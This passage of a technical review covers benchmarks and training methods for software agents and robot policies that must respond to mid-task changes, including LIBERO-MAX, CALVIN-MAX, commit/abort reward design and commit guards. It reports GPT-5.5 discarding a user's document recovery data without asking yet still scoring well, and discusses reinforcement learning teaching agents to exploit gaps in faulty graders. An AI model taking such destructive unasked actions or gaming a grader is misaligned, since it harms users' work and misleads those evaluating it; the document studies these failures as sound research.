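This is a good test of when to ask, but the shortfall existed from the start, so the agent didn't have to respond to a change. The score also depends mostly on the finished application, so an agent that left a record locked while it waited, or resumed without rechecking what it had read, could score just as well if the application was correct.

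Undoing an action is harder to score because the two usual grading methods give opposite results. Suppose an agent books the wrong room, cancels it and books the right one. A grader that checks only the final state would give full marks, even if another guest was turned away in the meantime. Gaia2's grader requires the number of write actions to match the prepared solution, so it would fail the agent for the extra booking and cancellation.

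A benchmark score can also fail to reflect a careless abort. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 had trouble with an office program and force-closed it five times. When the program offered to recover the open documents, the agent discarded the recovery data without asking the user. It still earned 75% of the points. The benchmark checks separately for harmful side effects, but only on some tasks.

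Mohammadi and colleagues and the developers of Cordon did score undoing, but they tested recovery software, not an agent's decision about what to undo. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) comes closer, using tasks from STT-Arena to score which finished parts an agent keeps, changes or discards after the user revises the request. In 150 cases, the new request contradicted a finished part. Keeping every finished part failed each time. When GPT-4o judged each part separately, 99.3% of the results were correct, and it saved nearly all the work that could be saved. In one case, it kept an outdated part and gave a wrong answer.

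Continuing from the saved work proved harder. In 120 runs with GPT-5, the agent succeeded 11% of the time when it started over, and 11% when it kept its finished work and the full record of its earlier messages. It succeeded 52% of the time when it kept the work but received only a summary of what was done and what remained. The old messages seem to have hindered the agent, rather than the old work.

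A test of how well an agent separates good work from bad doesn't measure what happens to people who relied on the work it discarded. To measure that, a test could run a second program that reads the same records and acts on them while the agent works. The score could then include every action the second program took because of a step that was half-finished or later reversed.

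## Tests of robot policies in changing scenes

If a robot drops a cup just after someone moves the tray, the move may have caused the failure, or the robot might have dropped the cup anyway. A tester can find out by repeating the attempt without the change. No two attempts by a real robot are quite the same, so the most careful comparisons use simulation, where a program can replay every movement exactly.

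### Pairs of runs that differ in one event

LIBERO-MAX, the simulated benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, contains 8,000 such pairs, 1,000 for each of its eight events. In the first run, the robot attempts its task undisturbed. In the second, the simulator replays the same movements until the robot's hand comes within 18 centimetres of the relevant object. It then introduces the event and returns control to the policy. The runs are identical up to that moment, so any difference in the outcome comes from the event.

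The event lowered the success rates of all fourteen policies by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. The most successful policy, MolmoAct2, fell from 80.3% to 66.9%. With the event, it failed 1,336 tasks that it had completed undisturbed, but completed 264 that it had failed without the event, a net loss of 1,072 tasks, or 13.4 points. SmolVLA had the smallest net loss, 11.0 points, but it completed only 26.1% of the tasks undisturbed, and with the event it failed more than half of those.

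Taking images more often did not eliminate the drop in success. Zhang and colleagues varied how many movements four of the policies made before taking a new image. In all 18 settings, the success rate was at least 11 percentage points lower in disturbed runs than in undisturbed ones. X-VLA, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 10.8% of disturbed runs with 2 movements per image and 39.2% with 16. It also did much better in undisturbed runs with 16, so the improvement was not specific to disturbed runs.

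### What one comparison cannot show

The loss in these pairs could have two sources. The changed scene may be harder even for a robot that sees it from the beginning, for example because the policy wasn't trained on that camera angle. Or the robot may fail because the scene changes partway through a movement. The first problem calls for a policy that works in more kinds of scene, and the second for a better way to change a movement already under way.

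To separate them for one event, Zhang and colleagues had three policies attempt 1,000 tasks with the camera already shifted at the start:

| Policy | No shift | Shifted from the start | Shifted mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three policies did better when the camera shifted midway than when it was shifted from the start, so X-VLA's main problem was the new view rather than the interruption. But in 84 cases, a policy succeeded with the camera shifted from the start and failed when it shifted midway. In 13 of those, the robot had no old movements left to carry out, so outdated movements can't explain every such failure.

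This test covers only one event. A robot that starts with a shifted camera moves differently from its first step onward, so it may be in a different position than in the other runs by the time it nears the object.

### Adding a third run

Pakdamansavoji (2026), in *CALVIN-MAX*, applied a better-matched version of this comparison to all eight events and ten policies. In CALVIN, the simulation it builds on, a robot carries out five instructions in a row at a table with blocks, a drawer and a sliding door. Each case changes something during one of the five, and the simulator runs it three times:

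- *No change*: the robot carries out all the instructions undisturbed.
- *Change from the start*: the simulator replays the undisturbed run up to the beginning of the affected instruction, then makes the change.
- *Change mid-motion*: the replay continues into the affected instruction, usually until the hand is 6 centimetres from the object, before the simulator makes the same change.

The three runs share everything before the affected instruction. If S is the success rate on that instruction, the total effect of the change splits exactly into two parts:

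S(mid-motion) − S(no change) = [S(from the start) − S(no change)] + [S(mid-motion) − S(from the start)].

The first bracket measures how much the changed world hurts performance, and the second measures the effect of when the change happens. The second is negative if being partway through the task when the world changes hurts performance, and positive if the robot's earlier progress helps.

Pakdamansavoji developed the hypotheses on 672 cases, fixed them together with the analysis, and then ran each policy on 1,526 new cases. Of these, 1,377 use the same eight kinds of event as LIBERO-MAX, and the others push the robot's arm or make it drop a block. These are the results on the 1,377 cases for four of the policies and for the average of all ten, with the effects in percentage points:

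| Policy | No change | From the start | Mid-motion | Total effect | Changed world | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlamingo | 51.4% | 44.7% | 47.0% | −4.4 | −6.7 | +2.3 |
| π0.5 | 75.0% | 69.0% | 70.0% | −5.0 | −6.0 | +1.0 |
| X-VLA | 81.8% | 69.6% | 73.2% | −8.6 | −12.2 | +3.6 |
| GR-1 | 66.5% | 53.4% | 56.6% | −9.9 | −13.1 | +3.2 |
| Average of ten | 69.9% | 60.5% | 63.0% | −6.9 | −9.3 | +2.4 |

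For X-VLA, the total effect is 73.2 − 81.8 = −8.6 points. The changed world accounts for 69.6 − 81.8 = −12.2 points, and timing for 73.2 − 69.6 = +3.6. X-VLA therefore loses more when the change is present from the start than when it happens mid-action. Without the run that starts in the changed world, the 8.6-point drop could have been mistaken for an effect of the interruption.

All ten policies lost between 4.4 and 9.9 points. These losses aren't comparable with the larger ones in LIBERO-MAX, because the change took place in only 45% to 81% of each policy's cases and the rest count as no loss. In those other cases, either the robot failed an earlier instruction or the simulator found no valid way to make the change.

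### Spoiled views and moved objects

Five of the eight events alter what the robot sees: a camera shift, sensor noise, new lighting, new colours and distracting objects. These events reduced performance by 5.4 points less when they occurred mid-motion than when they were present from the start (95% interval: 4.3 to 6.4). For changes to the target, its destination, the path or the robot itself, timing had no detectable effect. The estimated difference was −0.6 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +0.9, so these changes could still be slightly more harmful mid-motion.

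The main hypothesis concerned the gap between the two groups, which was 6.0 points. The gap was positive for all ten policies but statistically clear for only four, so it is stronger evidence about the policies as a group than about any one of them. It had been 9.3 points on the 672 development cases, which shows why testing on fresh cases was worthwhile. The two groups are also not perfectly distinct, because the distracting objects are solid boxes that the robot can bump into.

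After a block moved, the robot's hand typically turned towards the new position within a few steps, in failed runs as well as successful ones. The hand passed within 3 centimetres of the old position in only 27 of 150 failures, so most failures did not come from reaching for where the block had been.

A smaller exploratory test, with 230 cases, changed the instruction itself. The policies completed the new instruction 9.4 percentage points less often when it arrived mid-motion than when they had it from the start. Only 4 of the 38 failed runs completed the old instruction instead.

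### Why being halfway helped

To find out where the benefit came from, Pakdamansavoji also tested rewinding the run after changes that affect only the view. When the view changed, the simulator returned the arm and the policy's memory to their state at the start of the instruction, kept the changed view and let the policy try again. All ten policies did 3.0 to 20.4 points worse than when they carried on.

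Part of that loss comes from having less time, because the rewound robot had to repeat its approach before the same deadline. When Pakdamansavoji gave the same reduced time to runs in which the change was present from the start, their results were within 1.8 points of the rewound runs for nine of the ten policies. This suggests that most of the benefit of a late change comes from progress the robot has already made.

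For the six policies that carry out several movements per image, another run discarded the queued movements but left the arm where it was. With X-VLA, this removed 4.7 points of a 6.2-point advantage over rewinding. Its queued movements, computed from a clean image, were better than those it computed from a spoiled one. An older observation can therefore be a better basis for acting than a newer one if the objects haven't moved. For FLOWER, MoDE and UniVLA, most of the advantage came from the arm's position and the policy's memory.

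### The cost to the next instruction

The eight events stay in place until the end of the chain, so a robot that completes the affected instruction still has to carry out any later ones in the changed scene. Pakdamansavoji took the cases in which a policy completed the affected instruction both with and without the change, and compared its success rates on the next instruction. All ten policies did worse after the change. Seer-Large's success rate fell the least, from 93.6% to 88.6%, and UniVLA's fell the most, from 89.0% to 72.2%.

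The timing of the change made little difference. When the policies completed the affected instruction in all three runs, they completed the next one 85.5% of the time with no change, 78.0% with a change from the start and 77.5% with a change mid-motion. A policy can evidently complete one instruction without having adjusted to the new conditions, and a test that stops after one instruction would miss the later drop in completion rate.

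### Restarting or carrying on

If a change spoils only the view, these results support finishing the current movement. Restarting discards the robot's progress and forces it to repeat the approach with the worse view. Before the next instruction, the robot should try to get the view corrected. Software can sometimes partly correct it. When Zhang and colleagues cleaned up noisy images before passing them to X-VLA, its success rate after the noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7%, compared with about 67% when undisturbed.

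If an object has moved, the results favour neither restarting nor carrying on. The run in which the change was present from the start approximates a restart that takes no time, and carrying on did about as well on average. A direct test of rewinding after physical changes also found no clear benefit, but it had only 67 to 79 cases for each of three policies. Restarting also looks better in simulation than it would on a real robot, because the simulation puts the arm back instantly, while a real arm has to travel back, possibly past a new obstacle.

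An average effect near zero can include cases where restarting would help and others where it would hurt. Using the policy FLOWER, Pakdamansavoji tested a simple rule for telling these cases apart. Every two movements, the policy predicted a new chunk, and the robot switched to it if it differed strongly from the queued movements. The rule recovered 1.5 of the 8.5 points lost to physical changes, but lost 1.8 points after changes to the view. Both figures could be due to chance, and the runs took about five times as long. Even discarding the queue at the exact moment of a physical change recovered only 2.3 points, so outdated movements were probably not FLOWER's main problem.

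Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, let the robot do more than restart or carry on after a disturbance. Before the robot moves, their policy generates a series of images of the task going well. After a disturbance, a small trained model picks one of these as the next target, which may mean going back a stage, repeating one or skipping ahead. In simulated tests with disturbances near the grasp, this method raised the success rate from 56.3% to 74.0% when the researchers supplied the moment of the disturbance. When the system had to detect that moment itself, the rate was 64.4%, so more than half the gain depended on knowing when to intervene.

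### What the simulations leave out

Each of these tests introduces one abrupt change, but a person in a kitchen may move several things, slowly or repeatedly. LIBERO-MAX doesn't measure safety, and CALVIN-MAX doesn't analyse contact with objects other than the target. A robot that completes its task after knocking over a glass could therefore receive full marks.

The policies also have no explicit option to abort. A run ends when the robot succeeds or reaches the time limit, so stopping in a safe state would score no better than failing until time runs out. Stopping would normally be the wrong choice in these tests anyway, because the designers tried to keep every task possible. One of CALVIN-MAX's developers checked 400 of its changed scenes and judged 398 tasks feasible and the other two unclear. To test whether a robot stops when it should, a benchmark would need tasks that become impossible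 or dangerous, and a score that rewards stopping safely.

### Tests on real robots

Real-world tests are smaller and can't replay a run exactly, but they show that some robots can adapt. *MotorMind* (2026) describes a system in which general vision-language models control a robot arm without training on the task. The system succeeded in 98% of undisturbed trials and in 92% of trials where a person moved or replaced the object during the task, with ten trials for each combination of object and destination. The trials weren't matched pairs, so the 6-point difference is only a rough measure of how much the disturbances reduced the success rate. *ARSTAG* (2026) reports selected recordings in which a robot grasped bricks and screws again after an operator moved them, but it gives no success rate.

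*Imagining Recovery* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoRe, a method that tries to recover without discarding finished work. CoRe uses the policy's internal features to detect that a run has become unfamiliar. It then finds a recent familiar moment and uses synthetic images to predict how the policy would have continued from there. The robot moves its arm, and any displaced objects that matter, to match that prediction before the policy takes over again. In tests on a real arm, the π0.5 policy succeeded in 9 of 20 trials alone and 17 of 20 with CoRe after a collision disturbed the arm. After the scene was rearranged, it succeeded in 4 of 20 alone and 19 of 20 with CoRe.

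CoRe achieves this partly by putting the world back as it was. This helps if someone bumped a cup by accident. If a person moved the cup on purpose, the robot would undo their change, much as a software agent does when it replaces a manager's new price with the old one. The success rate doesn't separate the two cases, so a robot that uses such a method needs a way to find out whether the person wants the object left where it is.

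## Training agents to respond to change

Most agents learn on tasks that a developer sets and a program scores, in environments that only the agent changes. An old observation is then as good as a new one, so checking again only wastes time.

### Why a still world teaches the wrong habit

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries different actions and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Suppose a safe completion earns 1 point, an abort earns 0 and an unsafe commit loses λ points. Looking again before committing subtracts c points, and the agent aborts if it finds an invalidating change. If such a change has probability p, committing straight away earns 1 − p − λp on average, and looking first earns 1 − p − c. Looking first scores higher on average only if λp is greater than c. With λ = 9 and c = 0.05, p has to exceed about 0.6%. If the world never changes mid-action, p is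 0, so the agent learns not to look.

Robots learn mainly from demonstrations, in which a hand close to a cup almost always goes on to grasp it, so they develop a strong habit of finishing the action. *DeRail* (2026) reports that when researchers replaced the instruction with "remain still", policies often carried on and sometimes completed the original task. Even after the researchers trained a policy on that instruction, it often failed to stop when the instruction arrived midway. A robot therefore needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on its learned policy.

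*ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the habit to recordings that keep one instruction from start to finish. These recordings rarely show two instructions leading to different movements from the same position, so the policy can mostly ignore the instruction. Three policies that each completed over 90% of single tasks managed only 25% to 40% of switches between those tasks.

Rewards don't necessarily teach an agent to look for information, either. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) reports training a language model on two tasks that required it to gather information over several turns. The reward rose, but the model's choices became no more informative. A useful observation adds little reward if the agent doesn't use it. For example, an agent that rereads a price but still pays the old one scores no better than one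 that never rereads it, so training doesn't reinforce rereading. The world didn't change during those tasks, and the problem could be better or worse when it does.

### Putting changes into training

Hui and colleagues used the same method as for their STT-Arena tests to generate 8,119 reinforcement learning tasks, although they did not use all of the tasks. Each task has a trigger with a condition and an effect. In one example of the method, an agent has to ship insulin to a clinic. Once the delivery vehicle is on its way, the clinic's closing time moves from 5 p.m. to noon, which the agent can discover by looking up the opening hours. Because the trigger depends on the agent's own progress, the change happens when the agent already has a plan to revise.

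Injecting a change into a robot simulator can accidentally alter the score. For example, if the simulator moves a block, the block may land where the robot was supposed to put it. In the CALVIN-MAX test, Pakdamansavoji therefore accepts a change only if the task's pass-or-fail result stays the same while the robot holds still for 30 steps. In training, the same check would keep a robot from being rewarded for something the simulator did.

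Too many disruptions can make learning harder. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which tool calls failed at random with an error message. A 3-billion-parameter model coped with low failure rates, but a rate of 10% made training slower and less stable. At that rate, about 65% of tasks with ten calls contain at least one failure. The error messages also made these failures easier to notice than a silent change to a record.

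### Rewards for finishing and aborting

With the points above, committing earns

(1 − p) × 1 − p × λ = 1 − (1 + λ)p

on average, while aborting earns 0. Committing therefore pays only while p is below 1/(1 + λ):

| Penalty λ | Committing pays while p is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 99 | 1% |

The first row is ordinary pass-or-fail scoring. A failed attempt scores the same as an abort, so the agent learns always to try.

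As in the earlier comparison of expected losses, the threshold is higher if aborting leaves a half-done state. If that state does 2 points of harm, the abort should earn −2, and with λ = 9 committing then has the higher expected reward when p is below 30%. A reward of 0 for every abort would train the agent to abandon half-finished work too readily.

Hui and colleagues used a different reward, which for a solvable task is the share of checks that the final state passes. The insulin example has five checks, and an agent that ignores the new closing time can still pass three of them: a shipment exists, it is on a refrigerated vehicle, and the clinic is on the route. That earns 0.6 points even though the insulin arrives too late. Partial credit gives a weak agent something to learn from, but here it also rewards carrying on with a plan that no longer works.

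An agent can also learn the wrong probability that a change is invalidating. Suppose a warning sign is ten times as likely when a change is invalidating as when it isn't. If half of the training tasks contain an invalidating change, an agent that sees the sign should put the chance of one at 91%. If only 1 in 100 real tasks contains one, the chance is about 9%. With λ = 9, the agent should commit in the real task, but it has learned to abort. A developer can prevent this by ending the training with invalidating changes at a realistic rate.

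### Mixing harmful and harmless changes

If every change in training breaks the plan, as in STT-Arena, an agent can do well by treating all changes as harmful. If instead half the changes break the plan and half are harmless, and the agent scores only when it chooses correctly, always finishing or always aborting will be right 50% of the time. To do better, the agent has to work out which changes break the plan.

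Harmless and invalidating changes should also look alike. If invalidating changes always come with a red banner, the agent may learn to react to the banner instead of the change itself. Zheng and colleagues avoid this in ShiftGuard by pairing each harmful case with a harmless one that has the same outward signs. CALVIN-MAX includes a similar control for robots, in which a block moves and returns a few steps later.

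A high penalty combined with an even mix can stop an agent from learning to tell the changes apart. With λ = 9, an agent early in training that can't yet do so averages −4 points when it commits and 0 when it aborts. It soon learns to abort every time, and since every attempt then earns 0, it has nothing more to learn from. Starting with a penalty of 0.5 would avoid this, because committing then earns 0.25 on average. The developer can raise the penalty as the agent improves.

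### What a faulty grader teaches

A wrong verdict in a test spoils one result, but in training it rewards the behaviour that produced it. If the grader misses a share m of unsafe commits and scores them as safe, committing pays while

p < 1/((1 − m)(1 + λ)).

With λ = 9, a grader that misses half of the unsafe completions raises the threshold for aborting from a 10% risk to a 20% risk. A grader that marks safe completions as unsafe makes the agent abort too often. If it mislabels more than 10% of them, aborting earns more reward than completing the task, even when nothing changes.

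The insulin example contains errors of this sort. The user's deadline is 8 a.m., but the checklist uses 10 a.m., so a delivery at 9:30 passes the check even though it is late. Another check accepts any shipment record for that insulin, including one the agent made before the change. Hui and colleagues describe human review of the 227 test tasks, but not of the thousands they generated for training.

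Kadu and colleagues propose using EnvOS for reinforcement learning but have not trained an agent with it. Their grader missed over a third of the damaged records in its hardest test, so it would need more work before being used for training. Reinforcement learning tends to teach agents to exploit such gaps, because an agent that hits one by chance is rewarded for it.

### Training a language model to replan

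Hui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen-3-4B, in two stages. It first learned from 2,212 successful runs, which another language model had edited to remove the three errors the researchers had seen in failed runs. In the edited runs, the agent diagnoses the cause of a problem before retrying, rereads the current state before continuing, and checks the final result. The model then practised on generated tasks with reinforcement learning, for up to 100 rounds of 32 tasks, with four attempts at each task.

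| Training | Solvable tasks | Impossible tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 10.0% | 10.6% |
| Edited runs | 19.6% | 61.1% | 25.1% |
| Edited runs, then reinforcement learning | 21.5% | 64.4% | 27.2% |

Most of the gain came from training on the edited runs. The model trained on unedited runs scored 23.1% but made about 33 tool calls per task, compared with 15 for the model trained on edited runs. Reinforcement learning added only 2 points, roughly twice the typical variation between runs.

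Impossible tasks make up 13% of the test but account for about 43% of the total improvement. The model may have learned to recognise impossible tasks, or it may have become quicker to declare any task impossible. To tell these apart, the researchers would have to report how often it gave up on solvable tasks.

According to the paper's abstract, the trained model outperforms frontier models, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 35.4% on the same test. Matching the much larger GLM-5.1 is still a good result for a 4-billion-parameter model. But the same language model generated the training and test tasks, so some of the gain may not carry over to changes in a different style.

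### Teaching robots to switch tasks

Recording a demonstration of every possible switch isn't practical. Ten tasks have 90 ordered pairs, and a user can interrupt each at many moments. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, instead made training examples out of ordinary recordings:

- If the instruction matches the recording, the policy learns the movements that came next.
- If the instruction is for another task and the robot is touching an object, the policy learns the recorded movements in reverse, which would put a lifted object back.
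- If the instruction is for another task and the robot is touching nothing, the policy learns to move straight to the usual starting position for the new task.

A vision-language model labelled when the gripper was in contact. It was right about 81% of the time, which was accurate enough for training. Li and colleagues tested switches in simulation at three moments:

| Policy | No switch | Before contact | During contact | After the action |
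|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 92.3% | 40.7% | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0% | 40.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| SwitchVLA | 93.0% | 93.5% | 50.9% | 68.7% |

On two real robots, SwitchVLA succeeded in over 95% of task switches during contact, while π0 succeeded in none. However, the scoring favoured SwitchVLA, because a switch counted as a success only if the robot first did what SwitchVLA's design prescribes, such as putting an object back. A policy could therefore fail even if it completed the new task in another way.

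ReSteer concentrates its new training data on moments when the instruction has little effect on the robot's next movement. It measures this effect in bits, as how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about that movement. If two instructions are equally likely and one always sends the hand left and the other right, the result is 1 bit. If both always send it left, the result is 0, and switching between them can't redirect the robot. From moments with little effect, ReSteer generates a direct movement to a similar stage of the new task, then continues that task. In simulation, the policy then also trains on its own successful switches between tasks.

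Chen and colleagues report that in a real kitchen, the generated switches raised switching success from 33% to 73%, while single-task success fell from 90% to 85%. Their detailed results for five switches average 40% without the generated switches and 84% with them, so the exact gain is unclear. In those results, the entire gain came from switches made before the robot had grasped anything, where success rose from 20% to 93%. Success stayed at 80% when the robot was carrying a bowl and at 60% after it had closed the oven.

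*DeRail* offers a correction that needs no training. In its simplest form, the software asks the policy for a movement under the new instruction and another under the old one, then exaggerates the difference:

movement = new + w × (new − old).

Suppose the new instruction would move the robot 1 centimetre right and 3 forward, and the old one would move it 3.5 centimetres straight forward. With w = 0.6, the robot moves 1.6 centimetres right and 2.7 forward, further from its old path. The full version steers away from every known task whose usual path passes nearby. It raised π0.5's success on one set of simulated switches from 5.8% to 54.6%. On a real arm, π0 succeeded in 52 of 80 switches with the correction and 22 of 80 without it. The correction can't help where both instructions produce the same movement.

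The corrected runs are also useful as demonstrations of recovery. The researchers trained π0.5 on successful corrected runs and then tested it without the correction. Its success rate rose from 23.3% to 57.1%. Training on the same number of successful uncorrected runs raised it to only 32.5%, so the quality of the recoveries matters as well as their number. For later switches that π0.5 hadn't trained on, training on corrected runs raised the rate from 5.8% to 23.8%. In these tests, applying the correction while the robot moved worked better than training on the corrected runs, but on another benchmark training worked better.

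### Learning when only part of a chunk runs

A robot that computes its next chunk of movements while it is moving discards part of every chunk, and most reinforcement learning ignores this. *SmoothRL* (Gao, Nong and colleagues, 2026) uses chunks of 32 movements, at 30 movements a second. While the robot computes a new chunk, it makes 6 movements from the previous one, so it skips the first 6 in the new chunk. It carries out the next 6 and discards the last 20 when another chunk takes over.

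During training, SmoothRL adjusts only the 6 movements that the robot carried out. Adjusting all 32 according to the outcome would credit or blame movements that the robot never made. A second network, which estimates how well the attempt will go, also receives the 6 movements from the previous chunk because they affect where the robot starts.

After 250 practice runs, a robot's success at tossing an object into a bin rose from 7 of 18 attempts to 17 of 18. Its success at capping a pen rose from 1 of 12 to 10 of 12, and at cutting open a box from 3 of 10 to 9 of 10, though the box result had dropped to 2 of 10 after 150 runs. People helped during practice by adjusting the robot's movements or taking over control. For the most distant bins, adjusting worked about 80% of the time and taking over about 30%, because it was hard to take over without interrupting the swing.

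These results show that a robot can learn precise, fast tasks while discarding most of each chunk. The experiments didn't compare SmoothRL with ordinary reinforcement learning, and no object in them moved by itself. SmoothRL waits for a fixed 0.2 seconds even when a chunk is ready sooner, so a change that happens just after an image is taken can take 0.4 seconds to affect the movement. A natural next experiment would be to train SmoothRL with changes during practice.

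### Learning what can be undone

In earlier work, from 2018, Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues tried to have a robot learn which actions are reversible instead of asking people to label them. They trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return to the starting state. The second policy also estimated how likely it was to succeed from each state. If an action made a return too unlikely, the robot stopped the task and went back while it still could. This reduced the number of times a person had to reset the robot.

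In 2021, Nathan Grinsztajn and colleagues estimated reversibility from the order of events. They trained a network to predict which of two moments from the agent's experience came first. If a vase is whole in one and broken in the other, the order is obvious, which suggests that the change can't be undone. If a door is open in one and closed in the other, either could have come first. An agent can then avoid or reject actions that the network classifies as irreversible. In the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, it can avoid pushing a box into a corner, where the box would be stuck.

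The method can wrongly label an action irreversible because nobody undoes it in the recordings, such as opening a door that nobody then closes. It also can't detect effects outside the recordings, such as a client rearranging their week after reading an email.

SwitchVLA continues this work, but its policy learns a reverse movement without estimating whether that movement will restore the scene. Reversing a lift puts a cup back, but reversing a push withdraws the hand and leaves the object where it was pushed. For software tools, Waghmare and Sufi relied on labels with human review, which makes sense because an agent can't safely find out that a payment is final by making one. Learned resets haven't replaced people in robot training either. In the SmoothRL experiments, the scene still had to be reset after every attempt.

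### Training the model or building in the check

When a record may change just before a write, the evidence favours a check in the tool. In simulated tests by Zheng and colleagues, most of the small models made unsafe writes in 41.7% of decisions when no guard was present. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, made them in 38.5% and 41.7% of decisions. The models' stated confidence was almost useless for telling safe proposals from unsafe ones. Training could hardly have prevented the unsafe writes, because the models had no way to see the change. With a commit guard, none of the same proposals led to an unsafe write under the listed conditions.

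Changing what the agent sees can also work without training. When Kadu and colleagues showed the current clinic location at confirmation, Opus 5 went from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. The gain was much larger than Hui and colleagues got from training, although the tasks were very different and the interface supplied the one fact that mattered.

A developer can also train a separate watcher without changing the agent, as Su and colleagues did with NightWatch. They recorded an ordinary agent at work and used later frames to label what was happening in earlier ones. A larger model supplied the label where the recording didn't settle it. They added artificial screens to cover rare events such as dialog boxes. The watcher, trained for one narrow judgment, was faster and more successful in the same role than a general decision model over 30 times its size.

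Agents still need training to do what a guard can't. A guard can block a purchase at the wrong price, but it can't find another supplier or diagnose why a route is closed. It also misses conditions that nobody listed. A robot has no database that can reject a grasp, so its policy has to respond when a cup has moved, with a separate safety system to stop the robot if necessary.

An agent trained with guards may come to depend on them. If a blocked write loses the agent only 0.1 points instead of 9, attempting the write is worthwhile until the chance of an invalidating change reaches about 91%. Taking that risk is sensible with a reliable guard but dangerous without one. Developers should therefore train agents on both guarded and unguarded tools, tell them which tools are guarded, and keep the full penalty for unsafe writes where no guard exists.
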